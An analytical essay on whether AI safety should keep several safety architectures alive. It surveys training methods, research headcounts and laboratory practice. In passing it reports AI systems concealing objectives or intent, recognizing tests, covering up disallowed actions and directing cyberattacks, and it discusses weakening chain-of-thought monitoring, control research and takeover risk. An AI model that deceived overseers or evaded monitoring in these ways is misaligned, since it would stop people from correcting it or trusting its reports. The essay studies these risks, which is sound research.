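# Should AI safety avoid converging early on one safety architecture?

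## What a safety architecture is, and three ways a field can converge on one

AI safety is the field that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether because people misuse them or because they behave in ways their makers did not intend. A developer's *safety architecture* is the combination of training method, safeguards and checks it relies on to keep a system safe. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have broadly similar architectures of this kind. The developer first trains a neural network to predict text from a huge corpus (pretraining), which gives the model most of its abilities. The developer then adjusts the model using examples and feedback on its answers (fine-tuning), tests the finished product, and adds filters and monitors. Each time a fault turns up, the developer corrects the model or adds a safeguard, a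 practice called iterative alignment.

If every leading laboratory did all of this in the same way, a fix that worked in one laboratory's models would probably work in the others', outside auditors could learn a single set of tests, and a small developer could copy a known method. But a flaw in the method would be in every leading model at once, and perhaps nobody would have done the years of work needed to find out whether a better one existed. Whether the field should avoid settling on one method early depends on the size of these effects and on whether laboratories could still switch afterwards.

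*Convergence* means that most of a field comes to use or study the same approach, by choice, by imitation or because a rule requires it. *Standardization* is convergence written into a shared document, test or legal requirement.

### The approaches

Eight approaches make up most of the menu. They differ mainly in what the developer has to trust.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) relies on people's ability to recognize good behavior that they could not write down as a formula. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), three processes run in parallel. The system acts in its environment and trains to maximize a predicted reward, a person compares pairs of short segments of its behavior, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices and so supplies the reward. For a language model, the person compares answers to a prompt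 instead. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call RLHF a default ingredient of many language-model pipelines, because its cost is moderate and it can be added on top of other fine-tuning. RLHF works only as well as the raters' judgment, and only if the reward model represents that judgment faithfully.

*AI feedback guided by a written constitution* hands much of the rating to a model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that RLHF is prohibitively expensive to extend to every novel situation, and Anthropic developed an alternative in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People write a short list of principles, a model judges answers against them, and its judgments replace the human labels for harm. To change the objective, a developer can edit the list instead of collecting new labels. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*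 (2026) describes the training process as otherwise similar to RLHF, so a laboratory that switches from RLHF can keep most of its training process.

*Weak-to-strong generalization* is for models that are more capable than their supervisors. The weaker supervisor labels examples, inevitably making some mistakes, and the stronger model trains on those labels. The hope is that the stronger model learns the intended pattern and outperforms its supervisor. Burns and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 and, as Dung and Mai report, found the effect on some tasks but not all. The effect was larger when they added a term to the training objective that favored the strong model's own predictions.

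In *debate*, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The judge doesn't need to be able to work out the answer alone, because each side gains by exposing the other's errors. The method assumes that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2023 that idealized versions of the game have equilibria that favor the truth, even when the dishonest debater is much stronger. Their result leaves open whether human judges and real models are close enough to the idealized ones for it to apply.

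In *iterated amplification*, a person divides a hard task into easier ones and passes them to weaker models, so that together they can do more than the person could alone. Training then distills this combined ability into a stronger model, and the cycle repeats. Every ability should therefore trace back to human supervision. The process requires human labor on task after task, and Dung and Mai know of no state-of-the-art system produced this way.

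*Interpretability-based intervention* changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activity. In representation engineering, researchers give a model inputs related to a concept such as honesty, find the pattern of internal activity that goes with it, and strengthen or weaken that pattern. Another method uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activity into high-level concepts. These could allow more precise control, but they are still hard to scale and evaluate.

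*Scientist AI* departs much further from current practice. It is meant only to predict, and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) described two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine that answers questions from those theories. The 2026 design centers on a "Predictor", which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on New Year's Day 2030, an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it might return 0.05.

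Two features of the training are supposed to make the Predictor safe. First, most text enters the dataset only as a record that somebody said something. If a company says its product is safe, the dataset records that the company said so and leaves open whether it is true. Second, the training signal doesn't depend on what happens after the system releases an answer, so the Predictor should have no incentive to steer events. A surrounding program then uses the Predictor to check the Predictor's own output. In LawZero's toy example, the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that a toxin recipe works and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would cause harm, so the system withholds the estimate.

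In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under stated assumptions, this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They argue that to cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries. Such patterns are a tiny share of the possible ones, and nothing in training rewards them. The result does not cover misuse by people or honest mistakes. It also assumes a step that sorts raw text into claims and facts. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this step but no finished algorithm.

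*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name *guaranteed-safe AI* to a family of approaches modeled on the certification of aircraft and nuclear plants, including one proposed by Bengio, a co-author. The developer needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification or at least bounds the probability that it does not. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. However, a proof holds only relative to the world model and the specification. Writing the specification can be difficult because harm is hard to define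 formally in general, although theoretical proposals exist.

### Which approaches keep today's training sequence

RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability-based intervention all fit the sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning, and Dung and Mai judge them largely compatible. A laboratory can therefore layer them, a strategy called *defense in depth*, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as "multiple layers of independent safeguards". The independence is important, but Dung and Mai's comparison of failure modes suggests that several of these layers would fail in the same conditions.

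Debate and iterated amplification fit this sequence less easily. Both assume that a model acquires its abilities and alignment in one process, whereas today pretraining supplies the abilities and fine-tuning mostly draws them out. Debate may be adaptable, for instance by replacing the human judge with a reward model. Amplification would teach a model its skills without pretraining, so it would replace the sequence.

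Scientist AI would replace it too, at least in the long-term plan, which trains the Predictor from scratch toward a different target. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a more modest use, in which the Predictor is a supervisor within a wider set of controls. For example, when an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. A laboratory that used it this way would need a second model but could keep the first.

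Guaranteed-safe AI mainly concerns what a developer must show, and leaves the training of the agent fairly open. Its largest recent shift has come from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In 2024, ARIA's Safeguarded AI program set out to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped a planned machine-learning team because general-purpose models were about to supply the necessary skills anyway. By May 2026, the program's director, Ammann, considered timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely, as described in *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million meant for fine-tuning had gone into tools that help AI agents produce formally verified software and other designs. The program began as an attempt to change the terms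 on which anyone deploys powerful AI, and has largely become a toolkit for use with the models that the prevailing method produces.

### Research, practice and rules

A field can converge in what its researchers study, in what its laboratories do, or in the rules that bind them. It often converges in one of these ways without converging in the others.

AI laboratories share the practice of RLHF without a shared rule requiring it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF as a common and well-established way to train models toward desirable behavior. The few governance frameworks that governments and international organizations had created by then dealt largely with transparency and risk assessment, and laboratories had adopted RLHF without waiting for them. Companies have also adopted safety policies before the law required them in most places.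 According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, at least 12 companies had published a framework of tests and safeguards for their most capable models by November 2025, while only a limited number of jurisdictions have begun to put risk-management requirements into law.

Debate is an example of convergence in research without adoption in practice. It has had a research community since 2018 and has a body of theorems, but Dung and Mai (2025) knew of no demonstration inside a highly capable general system. Debate never took up most of the field's effort, so this convergence was small, but a larger community could converge in the same way. Researchers may choose a method because they can analyze it, while laboratories may not adopt it because it costs too much or does not fit their pipeline.

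The European Union's AI Act is an example of a rule without a shared method. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *Position* that the Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", but that its discussion of auditing does not distinguish between kinds of alignment. On their reading, one auditor could look for demographic bias and another could test whether a model can copy itself onto new machines, and both could believe they were complying with the Act.

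### A shared goal and a shared method

The ambiguity in the Act is one example of a wider problem. In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński examine what has to conform to what in each use of the word "alignment". They find three main answers.

| Conception | What has to conform | To what | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | The measurable behavior of a model | The developer's intentions | A model invents facts in its answer |
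| Social judiciousness | A deployed system in its social setting | An outside ethical standard | A recommender system maximizes clicks and deepens polarization |
| Takeover avoidance | The target that a very capable system optimizes for | Targets that do not lead it to take control | A system conceals its objective until people can no longer interfere |

Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one of these can set back another. The recommender system in the table is a success by the standard of task reliability. Getting models to invent fewer facts would reduce misinformation, which is good for social judiciousness. But it also makes models more competent, which somebody worried about takeover may not want without specific countermeasures. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to keep objectionable content out of its written reasoning makes the reasoning look better, but may also teach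 the model to hide its intent.

One could object that such conflicts are rare, and Jha and colleagues partly agree. Filtering harmful material out of training data serves both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of useful abilities, and outside evaluations can help with every goal. But they reply that anyone who claims broad harmony should argue for it, and that they have not found such an argument in the published literature. That seems fair, but their own case is conceptual and includes no measurements. They leave it to experiment whether work to reduce invented facts really increases a model's capacity for scheming, so the conflicts are possible but nobody knows how large they are.

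Even so, the distinction affects what RLHF's popularity is evidence for. The method has commercial value because it makes assistants more helpful and reduces insults and other output that companies want to avoid for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Its spread is decent evidence that it improves task reliability, but much weaker evidence that it helps prevent takeover. Laboratories could agree on the method while their researchers disagreed about whether it addresses the danger that worries them. Researchers who share a goal can also disagree about the method. For example, a researcher at LawZero and one who works on debate may fear the same takeover but have almost no technical plans in common.

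### Why the order of choices might matter

Early convergence is worrying because a better method that appears later may not replace the first one. This can happen through *path dependence*, which means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. The extreme form is *lock-in*, in which users stay with one option because leaving it would do each of them more harm than good, even if a rival would serve all of them better. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled lock-in for competing technologies.

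Anyone with a limited budget faces a related choice between *exploration*, which is spending effort to learn about uncertain options, and *exploitation*, which is using the option that looks best now. For a laboratory, another round of RLHF on its next model is mostly exploitation. Training a large Scientist AI from scratch would be expensive exploration. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be substantially less capable than conventionally trained ones for the foreseeable future, so a company in a race has a strong reason to leave the experiment to somebody else.

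## How far AI safety research and practice have already converged

The closest thing to a headcount of AI safety research is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. It sorts about 800 links to papers, posts and other work, mostly from the year to November 30, 2025, into some 70 research agendas. For many agendas, it also estimates the number of full-time equivalent researchers, counting two half-time researchers as one. It estimates more than 500 for iterative alignment and far fewer for most of the alternatives.

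| Agenda | Full-time equivalents | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | more than 500 | 18 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their failures) | 100 or more | 57 |
| Reverse engineering (working out the algorithms inside a network) | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 | 44 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 | 5 |
| Control (getting useful work from a model that may be trying to subvert its safeguards) | 5–50 | 22 |
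| Weak-to-strong generalization | 2–20 | 4 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 | 2 |
| Debate | no estimate | 6 |

By these estimates, iterative alignment has at least 50 times as many people as Scientist AI, but it is far from the top of the last column, behind red-teaming, control and both kinds of interpretability. This is probably because Arb Research's 500 people are the teams that fine-tune models at most laboratories, who would have to do much of this work to sell a model even if nobody worried about safety. The 500 is therefore better evidence about laboratory practice than about what researchers choose to study. Without that row, the largest groups are people who attack language models or study their internals, and most of them work on one kind of system, though with different methods.

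Arb Research says its estimates are rough. Its team spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. They used only public information, left out work on misuse and policy, and mostly captured work that is easy to write up as a paper, so early and unusual approaches may have more people than the table suggests. The same person can appear under several agendas, so adding up the column would count some people more than once. The 2024 edition had about 300 links, but part of the increase since then came from a more thorough search. In *Methodology*, its account of how it made the review, Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year.

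Readers also found errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, pointed out that the three outputs listed there had working links but invented titles. The critique listed in the same entry did not exist, and its link was a placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up. Arb Research had used language models to filter links and extract details, one simple task at a time, and had reviewed the results. Invented titles don't change the headcounts. But if small entries were checked less carefully, the information on most of the alternatives is less reliable, because their entries are small.

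### What conference papers add

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers that ten machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They mainly wanted to learn how AI safety research treats anti-Black racism, but their classification is also the best available record of which safety topics grew.

Language models sorted the papers in two stages. In the first, an inexpensive model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro told it to choose safety or ethics in unclear cases, because the second stage could remove a wrongly kept paper but could not recover a lost one. In the second stage, a related model used a much longer prompt to judge how central safety was to each of the 3,172 safety candidates. This left 2,182 papers, and the model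 assigned each to one of 19 subfields in seven groups.

Silva and Oduro then had a model from a different family repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed on the group in 85% of cases, far above chance. They agreed equally often on whether a paper was centrally about its topic, but most candidates pass that test, so much of the agreement could be chance. One of the researchers also judged 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the study's labels in 96 of them. The labels are accurate enough for large totals, but a few wrong ones would change the result for a subfield with half a dozen papers in a year.

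Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Silva and Oduro report the changing mix as shares, so multiplying each share by the year's total gives the approximate number of papers.

| Group of subfields | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding models (mostly interpretability) | 55.9%, or 19 papers | 32.5%, or about 417 |
| Attacking and constraining models (robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling) | 18%, or 6 papers | 60%, or about 770 |
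| Agent foundations | 17.6%, or 6 papers | 0.6%, or about 8 |

The number of papers on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and optimization are, went from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Silva and Oduro write that the topic "almost disappeared", which is true only of its share of safety papers. The 2020 total is so small that a single paper changes the share by three percentage points, and Silva and Oduro mark the shares as unstable for any year with fewer than 50 safety papers. They found 37 papers on agent foundations over all six years, which leaves about 23 for 2021 to 2024, or roughly six a year. Agent foundations seems to have stayed about the same size while the rest of the field grew.

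This weakens the claim that the field has narrowed, if narrowing means that people abandoned the alternatives. The newcomers chose other topics. An approach that needs only a few dedicated people may be no worse off with eight papers a year than with six. But if an approach has to compete for students, grants and computing power with topics that are now about a hundred times larger, a falling share could hurt it even while its output holds steady. The paper counts can't show which case is closer to the truth.

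Safety techniques are fairly diverse, but the kinds of system they apply to are much less so. Research has arguably become more varied. More than half of safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models, compared with only a third in 2025, while work grew in several other areas, including red-teaming, safeguards and new ways to train for alignment. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training together made up 72% of safety papers from 2020 to 2025. But Silva and Oduro connect the growth to the spread of chat models, and most of these topics make sense only for a model that has already been pretrained and fine-tuned.

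Conference papers are also only a partial record of safety research. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, and much safety research appears only there. They found two papers on control in six years, whereas Arb Research listed 22 outputs on it in a single year. For agent foundations, Arb Research listed 10 outputs in 2025, with more under neighboring theoretical headings. Silva and Oduro also defined safety narrowly. Two other researchers, Roytburg and Miller, had classified 1,882 of the same papers as safety, but Silva and Oduro counted only 27% of those as safety and put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning.

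In 2024, Delaney, Guest and Williams mapped 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had released since the start of 2022. They found few or none on multi-agent safety, on systems that are safe by design, or on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result. Nobody seems to have repeated the count, but the gaps have probably changed. Arb Research's 2025 list includes, under Anthropic, a test of lie detectors on deliberately dishonest models, and it was the first edition with a separate section on multi-agent work. There still seems to be little work on safety by design, with five outputs on guaranteed-safe AI and two on Scientist AI across the whole field.

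### What the laboratories do

Practice has converged more clearly than research. Gavin Leech, who worked on the Arb Research review, wrote in its accompanying editorial, *AI in 2025* (December 2025), that the world's de facto strategy remains iterative alignment, "a stack of alignment and control techniques everyone admits are individually weak". Leech credited Anthropic with at least acknowledging that this is part of its plan. Leech notes that the editorial gives subjective impressions, and it draws on the same survey as the headcounts, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement.

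Arb Research summarizes the thinking behind iterative alignment as a series of assumptions, including that dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment, that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that tuning for wanted behavior also removes unwanted behavior. A company can use the method without believing all of these assumptions.

For their recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic both start from a written description of how a model should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic's is Claude's constitution, which developed from the short list of principles the company used in 2022. Anthropic now also measures its models against the constitution, and reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to it in an automated behavioral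 audit.

In October 2026 OpenAI moved closer to this approach, at least on paper, by rebuilding the Spec on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), relayed a Reuters report on the change and described it as an echo of Anthropic's constitutional method. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully live up to the new text, and said it was exploring training methods that would help them internalize the principles.

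In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. If the two versions are as similar as he says, the October update brought OpenAI's way of explaining its rules closer to Anthropic's without changing the rules much.

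Developers also test their models after training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' abilities and risks, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and alignment, with some outside testing by the evaluation group METR. OpenAI tests for alignment before letting its own staff use a model, and its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an evaluation process that can block internal use. OpenAI built some of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests after training had finished, to see whether good behavior carried over to new situations.

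OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor their own internal use of their models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude. In this internal use, OpenAI monitors the full record of what GPT-6 Astra and similar models do, including their chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts.

OpenAI and Anthropic have run into similar limits. A few days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the alignment section to warn that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, partly because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Both companies kept their basic method and added qualifications and further checks, as one would expect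 from iterative alignment.

The policies that determine when a developer must add safeguards also look alike. Silva and Oduro observe that these policies converge on weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control, whatever names the companies give these risks. But NVIDIA's policy also covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use.

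### Where they differ

The two behavior documents deal with different conflicts. Much of the Model Spec is about whose instructions take priority. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, with a "chain of command" to resolve clashes. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that the update also added a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

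Anthropic's constitution also includes hard constraints that Claude must follow even if it considers them unethical. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic noted that this was the first model to criticize this requirement. A model can presumably object to a rule and still obey it, but a company that trains a model to have ethical views has to worry about what happens when those views conflict with the constraints. This may be a smaller problem for a model whose training puts more weight on human intent. OpenAI's turn toward values and judgment could bring it closer to the same problem.

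Companies also differ in how openly they separate the model from its protections. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic explained that the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organizations that apply for access and pass verification. Anthropic can therefore tighten or loosen much of the protection against misuse without retraining the model. But Anthropic accepted that the classifiers screening for dangerous requests in Fable 5.1 would also block some harmless ones.

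OpenAI puts some of its protection earlier. In its account of GPT-5.6, OpenAI described using classifiers to keep some harmful material out of the training data. It also credits new training techniques with making GPT-6 Astra much harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its rules) than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a change from late 2025, when Leech thought that models themselves were not becoming much more robust and that most practical gains came from external safeguards. Both companies train their models and add outer layers, so they differ mainly in emphasis.

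The laboratories' research differs more than their products do. Google DeepMind has a team for "amplified oversight", the family of ideas that includes debate, and Arb Research lists Brown-Cohen, who proved the 2023 results on debate, among Google DeepMind's researchers. In 2025 Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks, while Anthropic published tools for tracing a model's internal computations. Anthropic also has teams for Claude's character and welfare. OpenAI published plenty of alignment research but had no public alignment agenda when Arb Research did its review. The companies that lead in iterative alignment are thus already working on some of the alternatives, which could make those alternatives easier to adopt later.

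Other developers differ mainly in how much safety work they do. As of late 2025, Arb Research found that xAI's safety teams nominally focused on misuse and that Meta described safety as integrated into its work on capabilities. It judged that Chinese companies often did not try to be safe, even in the ordinary sense of adding safeguards. A developer that skips most of the usual steps isn't testing another way to make a model safe, so it adds no useful variety of methods.

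Outsiders can't tell how similar the leading laboratories' methods are in detail. Leech complains that the companies do not disclose their full set of protections, so nobody outside can test the whole set or work out whether its parts would fail together. Red-teamers often don't learn which layer stopped an attack. Two companies that both report robustness training may be using nearly the same data and rewards or completely different ones, so outsiders can't tell whether a flaw in one company's version also exists in the other's.

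## The case for keeping several approaches alive

The leading laboratories depend on similar methods, and some of their own researchers doubt that these methods will be enough for much more capable systems. One response is to keep paying for alternatives, even while the alternatives look worse. In its strongest form, the argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Nobody knows which approach will work on AI systems much more capable than today's.
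2. Evidence from today's models may not carry over to those systems.
3. A line of research that people have abandoned is slow to revive.
4. A mistake may be impossible to correct.

If all four premises are true, the field can't pick the best approach in advance, may learn too late that it picked badly, and may not get a second try. The premises come from different writers, some of whom would probably not accept the conclusion.

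### Nobody knows which approach will work

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early statement of this uncertainty from an AI company, describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI.

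Anthropic proposed a portfolio of research to cover optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard AI safety would be. Most of it aimed at the intermediate scenario, where the company thought research would make the most difference. In the pessimistic scenario, the same research would produce evidence that could persuade the world to stop developing dangerous AI. Anthropic expected further work on techniques like Constitutional AI to achieve a lot if the problem was fairly easy. If it was harder, mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks, seemed the most promising approach.

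In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had since moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks. The team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's *Alignment* page now divides the alignment team's work into alignment training and "evaluation and oversight". So Anthropic still does several kinds of research, but two leading companies have cut back the same long-term project within about a year of each other.

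No one has yet found the answer to alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalize from training to new situations. He also described weaknesses in both of the main ways to train for alignment. Rewarding a model for following a written specification works well on average, but depends on how many situations the training covers. Choosing training data that gives the model good habits from the start can fail later, when the model trains on very hard goals and learns to bend its good-sounding thoughts to reach them. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

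If researchers knew which approach would work, they could fund it and keep perhaps one backup. But uncertainty alone doesn't determine how widely they should spread their effort. Christiano hopes, as Patel summarizes it, that AI systems will find the solution themselves. Jan Leike of Anthropic made a similar proposal in January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*. He thinks people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence directly. OpenAI also plans to build an automated researcher and work on alignment with it. Many of the people who are unsure which method will work have therefore converged on the same plan, which is to have AI systems help find out.

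A commenter on Leike's essay pointed out a risk in this plan. Human scientists catch errors partly because different groups make different mistakes. If a few closely related models do most of the research, they may share subtle errors of judgment, with nobody independent to catch them. Twenty approaches that the same model developed could therefore be less varied than they look.

### What today's models can show

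Leike's essay also contains some of the best evidence for optimism. To measure alignment, Anthropic gives an AI auditor a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown. The auditor tries to make the model under test misbehave, and another model judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much more aligned between May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions to training reduced one serious problem, agentic misalignment, to essentially zero. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise reports that more capable models have been more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

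If results like these carry over to much more capable systems, the field can try several approaches on current models, see which does best, and then converge. But Leike warns that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Anthropic made a related point in 2023, writing that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

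Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, reviewed the evidence in more detail in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophe from three possible sources of misalignment.

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | Looks increasingly unlikely; now 1–5% |
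| Reinforcement learning that accidentally favors a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that researchers could easily detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company | 20–25% | Researchers have barely met it, because developers do little such training yet |

Hubinger worries most about the last source because resources and power are useful for almost any long-term goal, so the training could reward a model for seeking them. The most reassuring evidence is about the source that already seemed least dangerous.

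Events in 2026 strengthen the doubt that current safety methods will carry over to more capable models. Lindsey notes that Claude and other systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Pachocki reports that in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of their training in other ways. Both researchers also think that reading a model's chain of thought is becoming a less reliable check, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. This is direct evidence that a safety measure can weaken as models improve, and it makes the second premise the best supported of the four. It doesn't show that any alternative would hold up better, since a Scientist AI would also have to generalize to questions unlike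 those in its training.

### Whether abandoned work can restart

Much less evidence supports the claim that research is slow to revive, but it is plausible because research depends on people who know what others have tried. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for years the default place to work on AI safety, kept much of its research secret. By 2022, outsiders complained that they couldn't tell which of its ideas had failed, or why. An approach can also fail because somebody tried it too early. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that debate and Constitutional AI can work only on large models, so a team that tested debate on small ones and gave up would have wrongly concluded that it doesn't work.

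AI may be making it much faster to revive an abandoned approach, though. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the research code for Leike's colleagues and could run many standard experiments mostly by itself. A few people with good notes might now restart a project that once needed a whole team. If so, the field could converge on one approach now, keep careful records of the alternatives, and return to them if the main approach ran into trouble.

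Hubinger gives four reasons not to leave the hard problems for automated researchers to solve later. Alignment research will probably still need a lot of human work when those problems arrive. Developers also have to align the automated researcher itself, which may mean solving some of the hard problems first. People who haven't worked on these problems won't know what to ask of it or how to judge its answers. Finally, a race between developers may leave too little time later. These reasons seem right, but they support keeping experts on each hard problem more than keeping a team on each method. Someone who understands why it is hard to supervise a system smarter than its supervisors can probably assess a new proposal for using debate without having spent years on that method.

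### A mistake that nobody can correct

In November 2026 Christiano told Patel that the risk of AI taking over within a year looked more like 10% than 1%. A takeover would be very hard to reverse. If developers could reverse every serious mistake, it would be reasonable to rely on iterative alignment and fix faults after release. Variety would still help, as it does in most engineering, but there would be little reason to give up much for it.

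The risk of irreversible mistakes is a reason to research several safety architectures, but it can also be a reason to deploy only one. Suppose that five companies each deploy a different architecture, each architecture independently has a 90% chance of working, and a single failure anywhere is catastrophic. The chance that all five work is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If all five companies instead used one architecture that either works everywhere or fails everywhere, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 90%. Using several different protections around the same system can still reduce risk, because harm then requires all of them to fail.

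### What kind of variety

By 2022 some people on alignment research forums thought that the newer groups, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, Anthropic and Ought, were too alike. These groups all differed from MIRI, but they all worked within current machine learning and on ideas close to Christiano's, such as iterated amplification. The people who saw this as a problem proposed letting many more schools of thought grow, at least in theoretical work, where a bad idea does little harm. Critics answered that developing the existing approaches further might lead to the best one, or that the resemblance might be a good sign if the groups had each reached similar views on the merits.

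Hubinger lists nine research directions, including interpretability, control and training a model to report its own intentions honestly. This is a broad program to somebody who expects advanced AI to come from large language models, but mostly one approach to somebody who wants an alternative to those models.

A related argument opposes settling early on a paradigm for alignment, meaning a shared view of which questions matter and what counts as an answer, which some researchers wanted. The goal "make AI well-behaved" leaves open what kind of AI people will build and what good behavior would be. If the field fixed its answers too early, everybody might solve the wrong problem, but if it waited for a full theory of a basic concept such as agency, it might wait for decades. The alternative is to keep several definitions in use and have each proposed solution state which one it assumes. The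 argument is now less persuasive on the question of what kind of AI people will build, since laboratories are building language models. It is still persuasive on the question of good behavior, since researchers continue to mean different things by "alignment".

In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) argue for something narrower, which they call *strategic diversity*. They say a developer should check a model with a different kind of method from the one used to align it. In their analogy, a cleaner turns on a ceiling light, sees most of the insects run under the sofas, and removes the rest. An inspector who uses the same light will find the room clean. Similarly, aligning and checking a model with the same measure can be "doomed to success", because training can push bad behavior to where that measure doesn't reach.

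Reis and La Cava take their design principles from immunology and security engineering. Immune systems use many kinds of cells and antibodies, and independent mechanisms check whether something belongs to the body. Security engineers layer different defenses and bring in independent auditors. For AI, Reis and La Cava want developers to combine tests of behavior with methods that look inside the model. They cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which four teams audited a model without being told its hidden objective. One team used both kinds of method to find the objective.

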